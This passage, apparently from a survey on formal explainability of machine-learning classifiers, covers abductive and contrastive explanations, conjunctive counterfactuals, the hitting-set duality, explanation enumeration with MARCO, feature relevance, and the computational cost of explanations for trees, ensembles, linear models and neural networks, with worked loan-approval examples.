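To build the closest-world counterfactual, we collect the inputs closest to v that have a different class, describe each one as a conjunction of its values, and join the descriptions with "or". Here this gives (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃). Dropping the values that each input shares with v leaves x₂ ∨ x₃, so the explanation is "if x₂ or x₃ were 1, the class would be 1". This is correct on the Stalnaker–Lewis account, because the closest inputs that satisfy x₂ ∨ x₃ are the two we collected, and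 both have class 1. But it doesn't hold over the whole feature space, since the input (0, 1, 0) also satisfies x₂ ∨ x₃ and has class 0.

Closest-world counterfactuals also take a lot of computation, because they require finding all the smallest CXps and every witness for each. If a feature can take any real value, there may be infinitely many witnesses.

### Conjunctive counterfactuals

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva propose a cheaper explanation with a stronger guarantee. It consists of features to change, the values to give them, and features to leave alone, and together these guarantee a new class whatever happens to the rest. A set Y ⊆ N is a weak conjunctive counterfactual explanation if there are a set Z ⊆ N∖Y and an input w that agrees with v outside Y such that

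∀x ∈ F: (x_Y = w_Y ∧ x_Z = v_Z) → κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

The input w is the witness and Z is the support. A contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal Y. A targeted version replaces κ(x) ≠ κ(v) with κ(x) = q.

In the example, Y = {2} has the witness (1, 1, 0) and the support {1}. Setting x₂ to 1 and keeping x₁ at 1 guarantees class 1, whatever x₃ is. Y = {3} has the witness (1, 0, 1) and an empty support, since x₃ = 1 guarantees class 1 by itself.

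The sets Y that qualify are exactly the contrastive explanations. Any witness w for a contrastive explanation meets the new condition if we put every unchanged feature into the support, because the guarantee then covers only w. Conversely, w always shows that Y is a weak contrastive explanation. The new explanation therefore adds only the support, and the definition alone doesn't require a useful one, since a support that contains every unchanged feature guarantees nothing beyond a single input.

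A good support comes from an abductive explanation of the witness:

1. Find a CXp Y of the instance v, with a witness w of class q.
2. Find an AXp A of the witness, as an instance of class q, with Y ⊆ A.
3. Return Y, the witness w, and the support Z = A∖Y.

The construction works because fixing the features in A at their values in w guarantees class q. The features in A that are outside Y have the same values in w as in v, so these are values to keep.

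Step 2 requires an AXp of the witness w that contains Y. To prove that one exists, suppose a set B guarantees w's class q but leaves out some feature of Y. Let u be an input that takes w's values on B and v's values everywhere else. Since B is sufficient, u has class q. But u differs from v only on the features in both B and Y, which form a proper subset of Y, and this contradicts the minimality of Y. The argument applies to every sufficient set B, so every AXp of w contains Y, and any of them can be used in step 2. This is stronger than what Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva state. Another of their propositions, that no AXp of w is a subset of Y, is true only for proper subsets, because in their example {3} is both the CXp and the AXp.

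For the refused applicant who is over 20 but has "no" for the other three features, {Purpose} is a CXp. The witness has "yes" for Age and Purpose, and its only AXp is {Age, Purpose}, so the support is {Age}. The applicant can conclude that an application for an education loan will succeed as long as they are over 20, even if their credit score and savings change.

### How conjunctive counterfactuals perform

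Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features. The models were gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Their method finished on every prediction. On the trees it took 2.1 seconds on average, while the closest-world method reached its five-minute limit on 428 predictions and took at least 52 seconds on average. When the closest-world method finished, it had to list 118 inputs on average and 17,697 in the worst case.

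The changes were also compared with those of three established tools that each return a single altered input: DiCE, Growing Spheres and the method of Wachter and colleagues. The conjunctive counterfactuals changed about two features on average for both kinds of model.

| Model | Tool | Features the tool changed, on average | Cases where the conjunctive counterfactual changed no more features |
|---|---|---|---|
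| Trees | DiCE | 2.3 | 87% |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 95% |
| Trees | Wachter | 20.6 | 100% |
| Networks | DiCE | 2.1 | 80% |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 9.8 | 97% |
| Networks | Wachter | 20.1 | 99.7% |

The large gap to the Wachter method doesn't come from a fair comparison, as they acknowledge, because that method minimises the total size of the changes, not their number. DiCE is the serious competitor. On the networks, it changed fewer features than the CXp in a fifth of the cases, which is possible because a CXp is only subset-minimal.

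The guarantee was much more useful for trees than for networks. On the trees, an average of 58% of the features were free to take any value, and only 0.2% of the explanations covered only the witness. On the networks, 17% of the features were free, and 22% of the explanations covered only the witness. Choosing a witness further from the decision boundary raised the share of free features to 22% and reduced the share of explanations covering only the witness to 12%. The average support on the networks still had about 19 features, so a user following a typical explanation would have to change two features and keep 19 others exactly as they are.

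Computing an AXp for the input that DiCE returns gives DiCE a guarantee too. The resulting explanations left almost as many features free (57% on the trees and 22% on the networks) and took a similar time on the trees. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva object that in 23% of the tree cases the AXp left out a feature that DiCE had changed. This looks easy to fix, because the new class is guaranteed whatever values the features outside the AXp have, so the user can skip changing them. The remaining changes might not form a CXp, but the advantage over DiCE with an AXp added is smaller than the paper suggests.

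### The dispute over "necessary reasons"

Darwiche and Ji call CXps "necessary reasons" and relate them to prime implicates, the counterpart of prime implicants. A clause (a disjunction of literals) is an implicate of a formula if the formula entails it, and a prime implicate if removing any literal breaks the entailment. They use the prime implicates of the complete reason, which is the disjunction of all the AXps. For the applicant with four yeses, the complete reason is (Age ∧ Purpose) ∨ Credit ∨ Bank. Its prime implicates are Age ∨ Credit ∨ Bank and Purpose ∨ Credit ∨ Bank, which contain the same features as this applicant's two CXps. Darwiche and Ji proved that this match always holds.

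Marques-Silva argues that "CXps are not prime implicates". AXps are prime implicants of the classifier, given the prediction, but the definition of a CXp is existential and requires only one input with a different class. He attributes the link with prime implicates to a separate line of work that depends on compiling the classifier into another logical form, which is impractical for complex models.

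The two claims are compatible because they are about different formulas. In the example κ(x) = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ with v = (1, 0, 0), the formula for class 0 is (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ ¬x₃. Its prime implicates are ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ and ¬x₃. The CXp {2} would correspond to the clause ¬x₂, which isn't an implicate of this formula, since (0, 1, 0) has x₂ = 1 and is still in class 0. So Marques-Silva is right about the classifier's own formula. But the instance has only one AXp, {2, 3}, so its complete reason is ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃. The prime implicates of that formula are ¬x₂ and ¬x₃, which match the two CXps, as Darwiche and Ji proved.

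The remaining disagreement is about computation. The complete reason exists whether or not anyone compiles the classifier, and for decision trees Darwiche and Ji write it down directly from the tree. For other models, Marques-Silva's worry is reasonable, because the linear-time method in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* starts from a classifier already converted into a suitable circuit, and that conversion can be the hard part.

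The word "necessary" can also mislead. For every necessary reason, at least one way of changing its features alters the decision, but others may not. In the college example, a low grade average and a passed essay change every feature in a necessary reason, yet the college still rejects the applicant. Darwiche and Ji explain that the rejection now has a different justification, because the values that the old and new applications share, a low SAT score and a failed interview, don't guarantee a rejection by themselves. A necessary reason is thus necessary for keeping the same decision with the same justification.

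Darwiche describes a stronger notion, the general necessary reason, which uses sets of values to ensure that every violation alters the decision. In his example, a classifier diagnoses a disease in Lara, a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Weight and blood type form a CXp, but only three of the six ways to change both alter the diagnosis. One general necessary reason is "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB". The only ways to violate it are to change Lara's blood type to O and her weight to either normal or underweight, and both changes alter the diagnosis.

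Other researchers use "necessary" differently again. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026), which classifies counterfactual explainers by the axioms they satisfy, uses "global necessary reason" for feature values whose absence always means a different class. Marques-Silva calls a feature "AXp-necessary" if it occurs in every AXp. The applicant with four yeses has no AXp-necessary feature, because {Credit} and {Bank} are both AXps and share no features, but the same applicant has two necessary reasons in Darwiche and Ji's sense.

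## How abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other

The complete list of an instance's abductive explanations (AXps) is enough to work out all its contrastive explanations (CXps) without consulting the classifier again, and vice versa. This is because a set X of features is a weak AXp exactly when the remaining features, N∖X, are not a weak CXp.

### The hitting-set theorem

A set hits a collection of sets if it shares at least one element with each of them. The theorem states that the AXps of an instance are the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa.

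To prove the first half, we show that a set X is a weak AXp exactly when it hits every CXp.

1. Suppose X shares no feature with some CXp Y. The witness for Y changes only features in Y, so it agrees with v on all of X, and it has a different class. X therefore doesn't guarantee the prediction.
2. Suppose X doesn't guarantee the prediction. Then N∖X is a weak CXp. Removing features from N∖X for as long as it stays a weak CXp leaves a CXp that shares no feature with X.

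The AXps are the subset-minimal weak AXps, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps. The same proof with the roles exchanged shows that the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps. If Y shares no feature with some AXp, then changing only the features in Y leaves that AXp's features fixed, so the class can't change and Y is not a weak CXp. Conversely, if Y is not a weak CXp, then fixing the features in N∖Y guarantees the prediction, so N∖Y contains an AXp, which shares no feature with Y.

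The loan applicant with four yeses has the CXps {Age, Credit, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}. Credit and Bank are each in both CXps, so {Credit} and {Bank} are both hitting sets. A hitting set with neither needs Age for the first CXp and Purpose for the second, which gives {Age, Purpose}. These three sets are the applicant's AXps. In the other direction, a set that hits all three AXps must contain Credit, Bank and either Age or Purpose, which gives back the two CXps.

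The theorem applies Reiter's result about faulty devices to classifiers. His conflict sets correspond to weak AXps, and his diagnoses correspond to CXps. Ignatiev and colleagues made this connection in 2020, and their proof is a single sentence that cites Reiter.

The theorem also helps to catch mistakes in lists made by hand, including one in the paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. Their running example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user "reads" or "skips" an item. It predicts "skips" for every long item, and "reads" for a short one if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, they give {Length, Thread} as the only AXp, but {Length, Author} is also one. If {Length, Thread} were the only AXp, {Thread} would be a CXp, because it would hit every AXp. But changing the thread alone does not change the prediction, since the tree also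 predicts "reads" for a short follow-up by a known author. The CXps are {Length} and {Thread, Author}, and their minimal hitting sets are the two AXps.

### Unsatisfiable subsets and correction subsets

Researchers who build solvers had studied the same relationship between sets of constraints for years. Suppose a SAT solver finds that no assignment makes every clause in a list true. We divide the list into a set B of hard clauses, which must stay, and a set S of soft clauses, which we may drop.

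- A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set U ⊆ S such that B ∪ U is unsatisfiable, while B ∪ U′ is satisfiable for every proper subset U′ of U.
- A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a set C ⊆ S such that B ∪ (S∖C) is satisfiable, while B ∪ (S∖C′) is unsatisfiable for every proper subset C′ of C.

An MUS is a minimal set of soft clauses that contradicts the hard clauses, and an MCS is a minimal set of soft clauses to drop to remove every contradiction.

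To explain a prediction, we use hard clauses to describe the classifier and require a different class. Each soft clause keeps one feature at its value in v. For the applicant with four yeses, the hard clauses ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, ¬x₃ and ¬x₄ describe a refusal, and the soft clauses are x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. The soft clause x₃ contradicts the hard clause ¬x₃, so {x₃} is an MUS, which corresponds to the AXp {Credit}. The other two MUSes are {x₄} and {x₁, x₂}. Dropping x₁, x₃ and x₄ leaves only x₂, which the refused input (0, 1, 0, 0) satisfies. So {x₁, x₃, x₄} is an MCS, which corresponds to the CXp {Age, Credit, Bank}.

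Ignatiev and colleagues proved that this correspondence holds in general. Existing algorithms for finding and listing MUSes and MCSes therefore need only minor changes to work on explanations. They also extend to SMT solvers, so they cover models that involve arithmetic. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, nobody had an algorithm for listing all the AXps of a prediction before this result.

### Listing every explanation

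Most methods for listing explanations follow an algorithm called MARCO (also eMUS), which comes from the work on MUSes. It uses two solvers. One proposes sets of features to fix, and the other is an oracle that tests them against the classifier. The method repeats these steps:

1. The first solver proposes a set X that satisfies every clause collected so far. If there is no such set, the list is complete.
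2. The oracle looks for an input that agrees with v on X and has a different class.
3. If the oracle finds one, N∖X is a weak CXp. We reduce it to a CXp Y by fixing more features, one at a time, as long as the class can still change. We then add the clause "fix at least one feature in Y".
4. If the oracle finds none, X is a weak AXp. We reduce it to an AXp and add the clause "leave at least one feature of this AXp free".

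These clauses never rule out an explanation that isn't on the list yet. A set that breaks a clause from step 3 leaves every feature in Y free, so it isn't sufficient. A set that breaks a clause from step 4 contains an AXp already on the list.

The table shows a run for the applicant whose four features, Age (A), Purpose (P), Credit (C) and Bank (B), are all yes. For each oracle call, an arrow points from the features that the call fixes at yes to the refused input it returns, if any.

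| Set proposed | Oracle calls | Explanation found | Clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ → (0, 0, 0, 0); {A} → (1, 0, 0, 0); {A, P} → none; {A, C} → none; {A, B} → none | CXp {P, C, B} | fix P, C or B |
| {P} | {P} → (0, 1, 0, 0); {A, P} → none; {P, C} → none; {P, B} → none | CXp {A, C, B} | fix A, C or B |
| {A, P} | {A, P} → none | AXp {A, P} | leave A or P free |
| {C} | {C} → none | AXp {C} | leave C free |
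| {B} | {B} → none | AXp {B} | leave B free |
| no set left | | | |

In the first row, the bank can still refuse the loan after we fix Age, so Age stays fixed. Fixing any other feature as well would rule out a refusal, so the other three stay free and form a CXp. At the end, Credit and Bank must both be free, so the first two clauses require us to fix Purpose and Age. The third clause forbids fixing both, so no set satisfies all the clauses.

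The last three explanations took one oracle call each because the first solver always returned a subset-minimal set in this run. Removing any feature from such a set violates a clause of the form "fix at least one feature in Y". The smaller set then contains no feature from some CXp, so by the theorem it can't be sufficient. So if the returned set is sufficient, it is already an AXp.

The run used 12 oracle calls, hardly an improvement on testing all 16 subsets. The method saves more when there are more features. With 30 features, the clause "leave Credit free" alone rules out more than half a billion sets.

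### How many explanations there can be

Even an efficient method takes a long time if there are many explanations to list. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote over 11 yes/no features, and all 11 are yes. Six yeses guarantee a majority and five don't, so every set of six features is an AXp. Changing six features to no leaves only five yeses and alters the result, while changing five leaves a majority, so every set of six features is also a CXp. There are 462 ways to choose six features from 11, so there are 462 explanations of each kind.

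The two lists agree with the theorem, because any two sets of six features out of 11 overlap, while a set of five shares no feature with the six outside it. One AXp never contains another, so by Sperner's theorem 462 is the most AXps that any classifier with 11 features can have. With 21 features, a majority vote has 352,716 explanations of each kind. Biradar and colleagues turn the AXps into one score per feature because, they argue, a complete list can be too large to understand.

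An instance can also have few explanations of one kind and many of the other. Suppose a lender asks ten pairs of yes-or-no questions and grants a loan if both answers in at least one pair are yes. An applicant who answers yes to all 20 questions has ten AXps, one for each pair. Each CXp consists of one answer from every pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 CXps. A MARCO-style run stops only when it has found every explanation of both kinds. It could find all ten AXps early and still have to list the remaining CXps before ruling out an eleventh AXp.

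Decision trees are easier, because an instance can't have more CXps than the tree has leaves. For each leaf with a different class, an algorithm can collect the set of features for which the instance fails a test on the path to that leaf. Changing these features is enough to reach the leaf. The CXps are the subset-minimal sets among those collected.

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, gives an example of a tree with four yes/no features. If x₁ = 1, the class equals x₃. If x₁ = 0, the class is 1 when x₂ = 1, and otherwise equals x₄. The instance (0, 0, 1, 1) therefore has class 1. One leaf with class 0 requires x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so the instance reaches it only if both features change. The other requires x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 0, so only x₄ has to change. The CXps are therefore {1, 3} and {4}, and the AXps are their minimal hitting sets, {1, 4} and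 {3, 4}.

### Relevant and necessary features

The tree tests features 1, 2 and 4 to classify this instance. Feature 2 is in none of the explanations, while feature 3, which the tree doesn't test for this instance, is in one abductive and one contrastive explanation. Reading the features off the path is therefore a poor way to find out which ones matter.

A feature is relevant for an instance if it is in at least one AXp, and irrelevant otherwise. Replacing "AXp" with "CXp" in this definition would not change which features are relevant. Suppose feature t is in an AXp X. Without t, X no longer guarantees the prediction, so some CXp Y shares no feature with X∖{t}. But X shares a feature with every CXp, so t must be in Y. The same argument with AXps and CXps swapped shows that every feature in a CXp is also in an AXp.

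Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that one reason to ask about relevance is to check for sensitive features. The applicant's age is relevant to the loan decision because {Age, Purpose} is an AXp, but an auditor who sees only the AXp {Credit} might conclude that age had no bearing on it.

A feature t is AXp-necessary if it is in every AXp, and CXp-necessary if it is in every CXp. By the theorem, t is AXp-necessary exactly when {t} is a CXp, and CXp-necessary exactly when {t} is an AXp. For the applicant with four yeses, Credit and Bank are both CXp-necessary, so the bank can't refuse this applicant unless both change. The refused applicant with yes only on Age has a single AXp, so its features, Purpose, Credit and Bank, are all AXp-necessary, and Age is irrelevant.

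Huang and colleagues show that deciding whether a feature t is AXp-necessary takes only one check of whether the other features guarantee the prediction. If they do, some AXp leaves out t, so t is not necessary. Checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction can be hard for a neural network, but here only t can vary. If t is a yes/no feature, flipping it and running the classifier again settles the question. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, prove that AXp-necessity can be decided efficiently for any model with yes/no features, including neural networks.

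They also define a feature as useful to the whole classifier if there is some input whose class changes when that feature alone changes. The useful features are therefore the ones that are AXp-necessary for at least one input. A feature can be irrelevant to one prediction and still be useful, as age is in the loan rule even though it is irrelevant for the refused applicant over 20.

### What it costs to decide relevance

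Relevance is harder to decide than AXp-necessity, because a feature t may be missing from every explanation found so far and still be in the next one. Listing every explanation would settle the question, but there may be far too many. Huang and colleagues prove that, to show that t is relevant, it is enough to find one sufficient set X that stops being sufficient when we remove t. Every AXp inside X must then contain t, because an AXp without it would make X∖{t} sufficient.

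Finding such a set is the difficult part. The table gives the known results for several families of classifiers. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For problems in the larger class Σ₂ᵖ, even the check may need an NP oracle.

| Classifier | Deciding whether a feature is relevant |
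|---|---|
| Decision trees | in P |
| Monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature's value never lowers the class | NP-complete |
| Free binary decision diagrams and d-DNNF circuits, two restricted forms of Boolean function | NP-complete |
| Formulas in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of terms) | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | in Σ₂ᵖ |

Feature relevance is easy to decide for decision trees because a feature is relevant exactly when it is in a CXp, and the leaves provide all the CXps. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extended this result from categorical to numerical features.

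For monotonic classifiers, Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is hard by reducing satisfiability to it. Given a formula Φ written as a conjunction of clauses, they build a classifier with two yes/no features for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and one special feature. The class is 1 if both features for some variable are yes, or if the special feature is yes and the values marked yes make every clause of Φ true. In the instance to be explained, every feature is yes.

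Each pair is an AXp on its own, so an AXp with the special feature can't contain a whole pair. It therefore gives each variable at most one value, and those values must satisfy Φ. So the special feature is relevant exactly when Φ is satisfiable, apart from an excluded trivial case in which one literal occurs in every clause. A fast general method for deciding relevance would also decide satisfiability quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

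One algorithm for monotonic classifiers resembles MARCO but stops once it can answer for one feature t. A SAT solver proposes a set that contains t. To test whether the set is sufficient, the algorithm runs the classifier twice, once with every free feature at its lowest value and once with each at its highest. If both runs give the same class, monotonicity guarantees that class for all values in between. The algorithm then frees t and tests again.

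Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote over three features and ignores a fourth, and all four features are "yes". To decide whether feature 1 is relevant, the solver might first propose {1}, which isn't sufficient, and then {1, 2}, which is sufficient but would not be without feature 1. These two proposals are enough to show that feature 1 is relevant. For feature 4, every proposed set either isn't sufficient or remains sufficient without feature 4. Once the solver has no sets left to propose, the algorithm returns "irrelevant".

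The experiments suggest that the worst case is uncommon, at least for these models. Huang and colleagues tested a separate method for d-DNNF circuits on 11 circuits with 183 to 513 features, querying 100 randomly chosen features per circuit. The average time per query was below 25 seconds on every circuit, though the slowest query took almost 16 minutes. They tested the algorithm for monotonic models on deep lattice networks, a kind of monotonic neural network, with 200 queries on each of five datasets. The average time per query was between 1.4 and 8.3 seconds, and running the network took at least 97% of the time.

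Between 85% and 100% of the features tested on the circuits were relevant. A user of those circuits therefore learns very little from knowing that a feature is relevant, and more from a proof that a feature is irrelevant. On the lattice networks, between 35% and 74% of the features were relevant, so relevance distinguishes features better there.

Random forests are harder because testing even a single set requires an oracle. Relevance then becomes a question of the form "is there a set such that, for all inputs, …?" Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva study this question in *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification*. A solver for formulas with both quantifiers could handle the whole question at once. According to Marques-Silva, however, proposing sets and learning from the failures, as in the monotonic algorithm, is orders of magnitude faster on random forests.

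## Computing an explanation and what it costs

Someone who asks why the bank granted a loan usually needs only one explanation. Finding one takes at most one oracle call per feature, however many explanations the instance has. The total running time therefore depends mostly on how hard each call is, which varies greatly between kinds of model.

### Dropping features one at a time

The standard method for finding an AXp is the deletion algorithm, which Ignatiev and colleagues applied to classifiers in 2019:

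1. Start with X = N, so that every feature is fixed at its value in v.
2. Take the next feature i and ask the oracle whether any input agrees with v on X∖{i} and gets a different class.
3. If no such input exists, remove i from X. Otherwise, keep i.
4. When every feature has had one turn, return X.

Each removal preserves the guarantee, so the result is a weak AXp. One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotone, so a feature that we had to keep early on can't become removable after we remove others. Suppose we kept i when the current set was X, so X∖{i} wasn't sufficient. The final set X* is a subset of X, so X*∖{i} is a subset of X∖{i}. If X*∖{i} were sufficient, the larger set X∖{i} would be too, which is a contradiction. We therefore can't remove any feature from X*, so X* is an AXp.

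The order in which we try the features can change the answer. The table shows two runs for the loan applicant with four yeses.

| Order | Feature tried | Other features still fixed | Refused input that agrees with them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, Purpose, Credit, Bank | Age | Purpose, Credit, Bank | none | drop |
| | Purpose | Credit, Bank | none | drop |
| | Credit | Bank | none | drop |
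| | Bank | none | (0, 0, 0, 0) | keep |
| Bank, Credit, Age, Purpose | Bank | Age, Purpose, Credit | none | drop |
| | Credit | Age, Purpose | none | drop |
| | Age | Purpose | (0, 1, 0, 0) | keep |
| | Purpose | Age | (1, 0, 0, 0) | keep |

The first run returns {Bank} and the second returns {Age, Purpose}. The algorithm can return any AXp of the instance if we try the features outside that AXp first, so users can start with the features they would rather not see in the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. When they went through the pixels from top left to bottom right, the explanations kept the bottom of the image and dropped the top, which made them correct but not very informative about the digit. They suggest starting with the pixels furthest from the centre, since the centre usually holds the most important information.

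To find a CXp, we reverse the procedure, as the MARCO-style method does. We start with every feature free and go through them in turn, fixing each one if the oracle can still find a different class with it fixed. One pass is enough, by the same monotonicity argument.

### Turning a model into a formula

The oracle needs the classifier in the form of constraints. Suppose the bank stores its loan rule as a decision tree that tests Age first. If Age is no, the tree tests Credit and then Bank. If Age is yes, it tests Purpose, then Credit, then Bank. On both sides, the first yes after the Age test leads to "grant", and the tree refuses the loan if there isn't one. It has seven leaves, two of which refuse the loan. Joining the conditions on the paths to those two leaves gives a formula for refusal:

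(¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄)

To test whether {Credit} is sufficient for an applicant with good credit, we add the constraint x₃. It contradicts both terms, so no refused input has good credit, and {Credit} is sufficient. For a single tree, we don't need a solver because we can check the paths one by one. A set is sufficient exactly when every path to a leaf with another class contradicts at least one fixed value.

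Trees with numerical tests become nested if-then-else expressions. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which checks the behaviour of boosted trees with an SMT solver, gives the recursive procedure. A leaf becomes its number, and a test becomes "if the feature is below the threshold, the left subtree's expression, otherwise the right one's". The model's score is the sum of the expressions for all the trees. The procedure also rounds thresholds and leaf values to the 32-bit numbers used by XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, because otherwise the solver could prove something about a slightly different model.

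Ensembles are harder to explain than single trees because every tree contributes to the prediction. To find a counterexample, the oracle has to choose one leaf in each tree so that a single input can reach them all. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of leaves.

*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Its boosted-tree model has two trees for each of three species of iris and predicts the species with the highest total. A flower with a petal length of 1.4 gets a total of 0.72 for Setosa, which depends only on petal length. With petal length fixed, the other two species can reach at most 0.64 and −0.42, so {petal length} is an AXp. Each limit is the sum of the highest leaf value still reachable in each of the species' two trees. In a larger model, the highest leaves of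 two trees may require contradictory feature values. The sum may then be higher than any input can reach, so the solver has to search for the true maximum.

For boosted trees, this search suits a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies a set of hard clauses while maximising the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, by Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, encodes the trees and the fixed values as hard clauses and uses the objective to compare another class's score with the predicted class's score. If no other class can match the predicted class's score, the fixed values are sufficient for the prediction. For random forests that take a majority vote, an ordinary SAT encoding of the paths and the vote is enough, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

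Neural networks need a different encoding. The usual building block is the ReLU unit, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. One of Ignatiev and colleagues' examples is y = max(2x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0). They encode it with two extra variables, a number s and a yes/no variable z:

- 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = y − s
- y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

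For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the sum is 1. Setting z = 1 would force y = 0 and s = −1, which violates the constraints. So z must be 0, which gives s = 0 and y = 1, the correct output. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the sum is −2, and the only solution is z = 1, y = 0 and s = 2.

A MILP solver accepts these constraints directly. Solving them is difficult because every unit adds a yes/no variable, so a network with k units has up to 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive units. The constraints can omit the final softmax layer, which turns the outputs into probabilities, because softmax doesn't change which output is largest.

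### Compiling the model first

We can translate the classifier once into a form that makes all later checks quick, instead of calling a solver for each one. Shih and colleagues took this approach, called compilation, using ordered decision diagrams. For the loan rule, a diagram in the order Age, Purpose, Credit, Bank needs four tests, while the tree needs six, because both sides of the diagram share the tests for Credit and Bank. Once we fix the order, merge identical parts and remove unnecessary tests, the diagram is canonical, meaning that classifiers that compute the same function have the same diagram.

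A d-DNNF circuit is a less restrictive target. As *ExplAIner* defines it, such a circuit combines literals with "and" and "or" under two conditions. The inputs to an "and" share no variables, and the inputs to an "or" are never true at the same time. These conditions make it easy to compute the fraction of inputs in class 1 after fixing some features. Each free yes/no variable counts as ½, and we multiply at every "and" and add at every "or". The fixed values guarantee class 1 exactly when the fraction is 1. For example, take the circuit

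(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃)

and fix x₂ and x₃ at 1. The fraction is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so {2, 3} is sufficient even though x₁ decides which of the two terms applies.

Besides the risk of exponential growth, compilation does more work than one explanation requires. For example, finding one AXp of a naive Bayes classifier takes polynomial time, even though compiling the classifier is NP-hard. Compilation makes more sense when someone has many questions about the same model and the compiled form is small. Researchers still pursue it for harder models, as in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026).

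### How the cost depends on the model

The oracle's question, "Does some refused input agree with v on X?", is in NP because, given such an input, we can check it by running the classifier. The opposite question, "Does X guarantee the loan?", is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers we can check the same way. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

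FP^NP is the class of problems that ask for an object instead of a yes or no and that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an NP oracle. The deletion algorithm shows that finding an AXp is in FP^NP for any classifier that has yes/no features and runs in polynomial time.

Linear models are among the easiest to compute explanations for. Suppose the class is positive when the score 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 2 is above zero, and the instance is (1, 1, 1), with a score of 4. Letting x₁, x₂ or x₃ vary between 0 and 1 lowers the worst possible score by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. A set of features is therefore sufficient as long as the reductions from the features outside it add up to less than 4. Naive Bayes classifiers with two classes work the same way, because each feature adds a separate term to the log-odds.

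Explanations are also easy to compute for decision trees and d-DNNF circuits, for the reasons given above, and for monotonic classifiers, where each test takes two runs of the model.

Marques-Silva also counts nearest-neighbour classifiers among the tractable families, citing *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), by Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the class of the most similar training examples. In the simplest case, with yes/no features, Hamming distance and a single neighbour, we can quickly test whether a set X of features is sufficient. For each training example u of another class, we build an input with v's values on X and u's values elsewhere, and classify it. X is sufficient if all these inputs get the same class as v.

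To see why, suppose some input that agrees with v on X has u as its nearest neighbour. Changing a free feature to match u brings the input one step closer to u and at most one step closer to any other example, so u stays the nearest. When several neighbours vote, copying a single example is no longer enough to determine whether fixing X guarantees the prediction.

Finding one AXp is hard for a random forest, even though it is easy for each tree in the forest. We can prove this by turning any formula Φ with n clauses into a forest whose features are the variables of Φ and one extra feature u. For each clause, one small tree votes 1 if the clause is true or u is yes. Another n − 1 trees always vote 0. Class 1 therefore wins only if all n clause trees vote for it, so the forest computes Φ ∨ u. We then explain an input that makes one clause false and sets u to no, which the forest puts in class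 0. If Φ is unsatisfiable, only u matters and the only AXp is {u}. If Φ is satisfiable, {u} isn't sufficient. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding one AXp of a forest would therefore let us decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

The same argument applies to boosted trees, since a forest is a special case with equal weights. It also applies to neural networks, because a network with one ReLU unit per clause can compute Φ ∨ u.

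| Classifier | Finding one AXp | Finding a smallest AXp |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models, naive Bayes with two classes | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision trees, d-DNNF circuits | polynomial time | NP-hard, in FP^NP |
| Monotonic classifiers with yes/no features | polynomial time | NP-hard, in FP^NP |
| Random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard in general |

### Finding a smallest explanation

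The deletion algorithm returns a subset-minimal explanation, which may not be the smallest one. For linear models, we can find a smallest explanation by freeing features in order of how much each can reduce the margin, starting with the least. No other set of the same number of features can reduce the margin by less, so this order frees as many features as possible. In the example above, we free x₃ and x₂, which together can reduce the margin by 3, and keep {x₁}. Trying x₁ first would instead have left {x₂, x₃}. Sorting the features takes most of the time, so the method takes roughly m log m steps for m features.

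For other models, Ignatiev and colleagues use a method based on hitting sets. It keeps a list of sets of features, initially empty, and repeats three steps:

1. Find a smallest set h that shares a feature with every set on the list.
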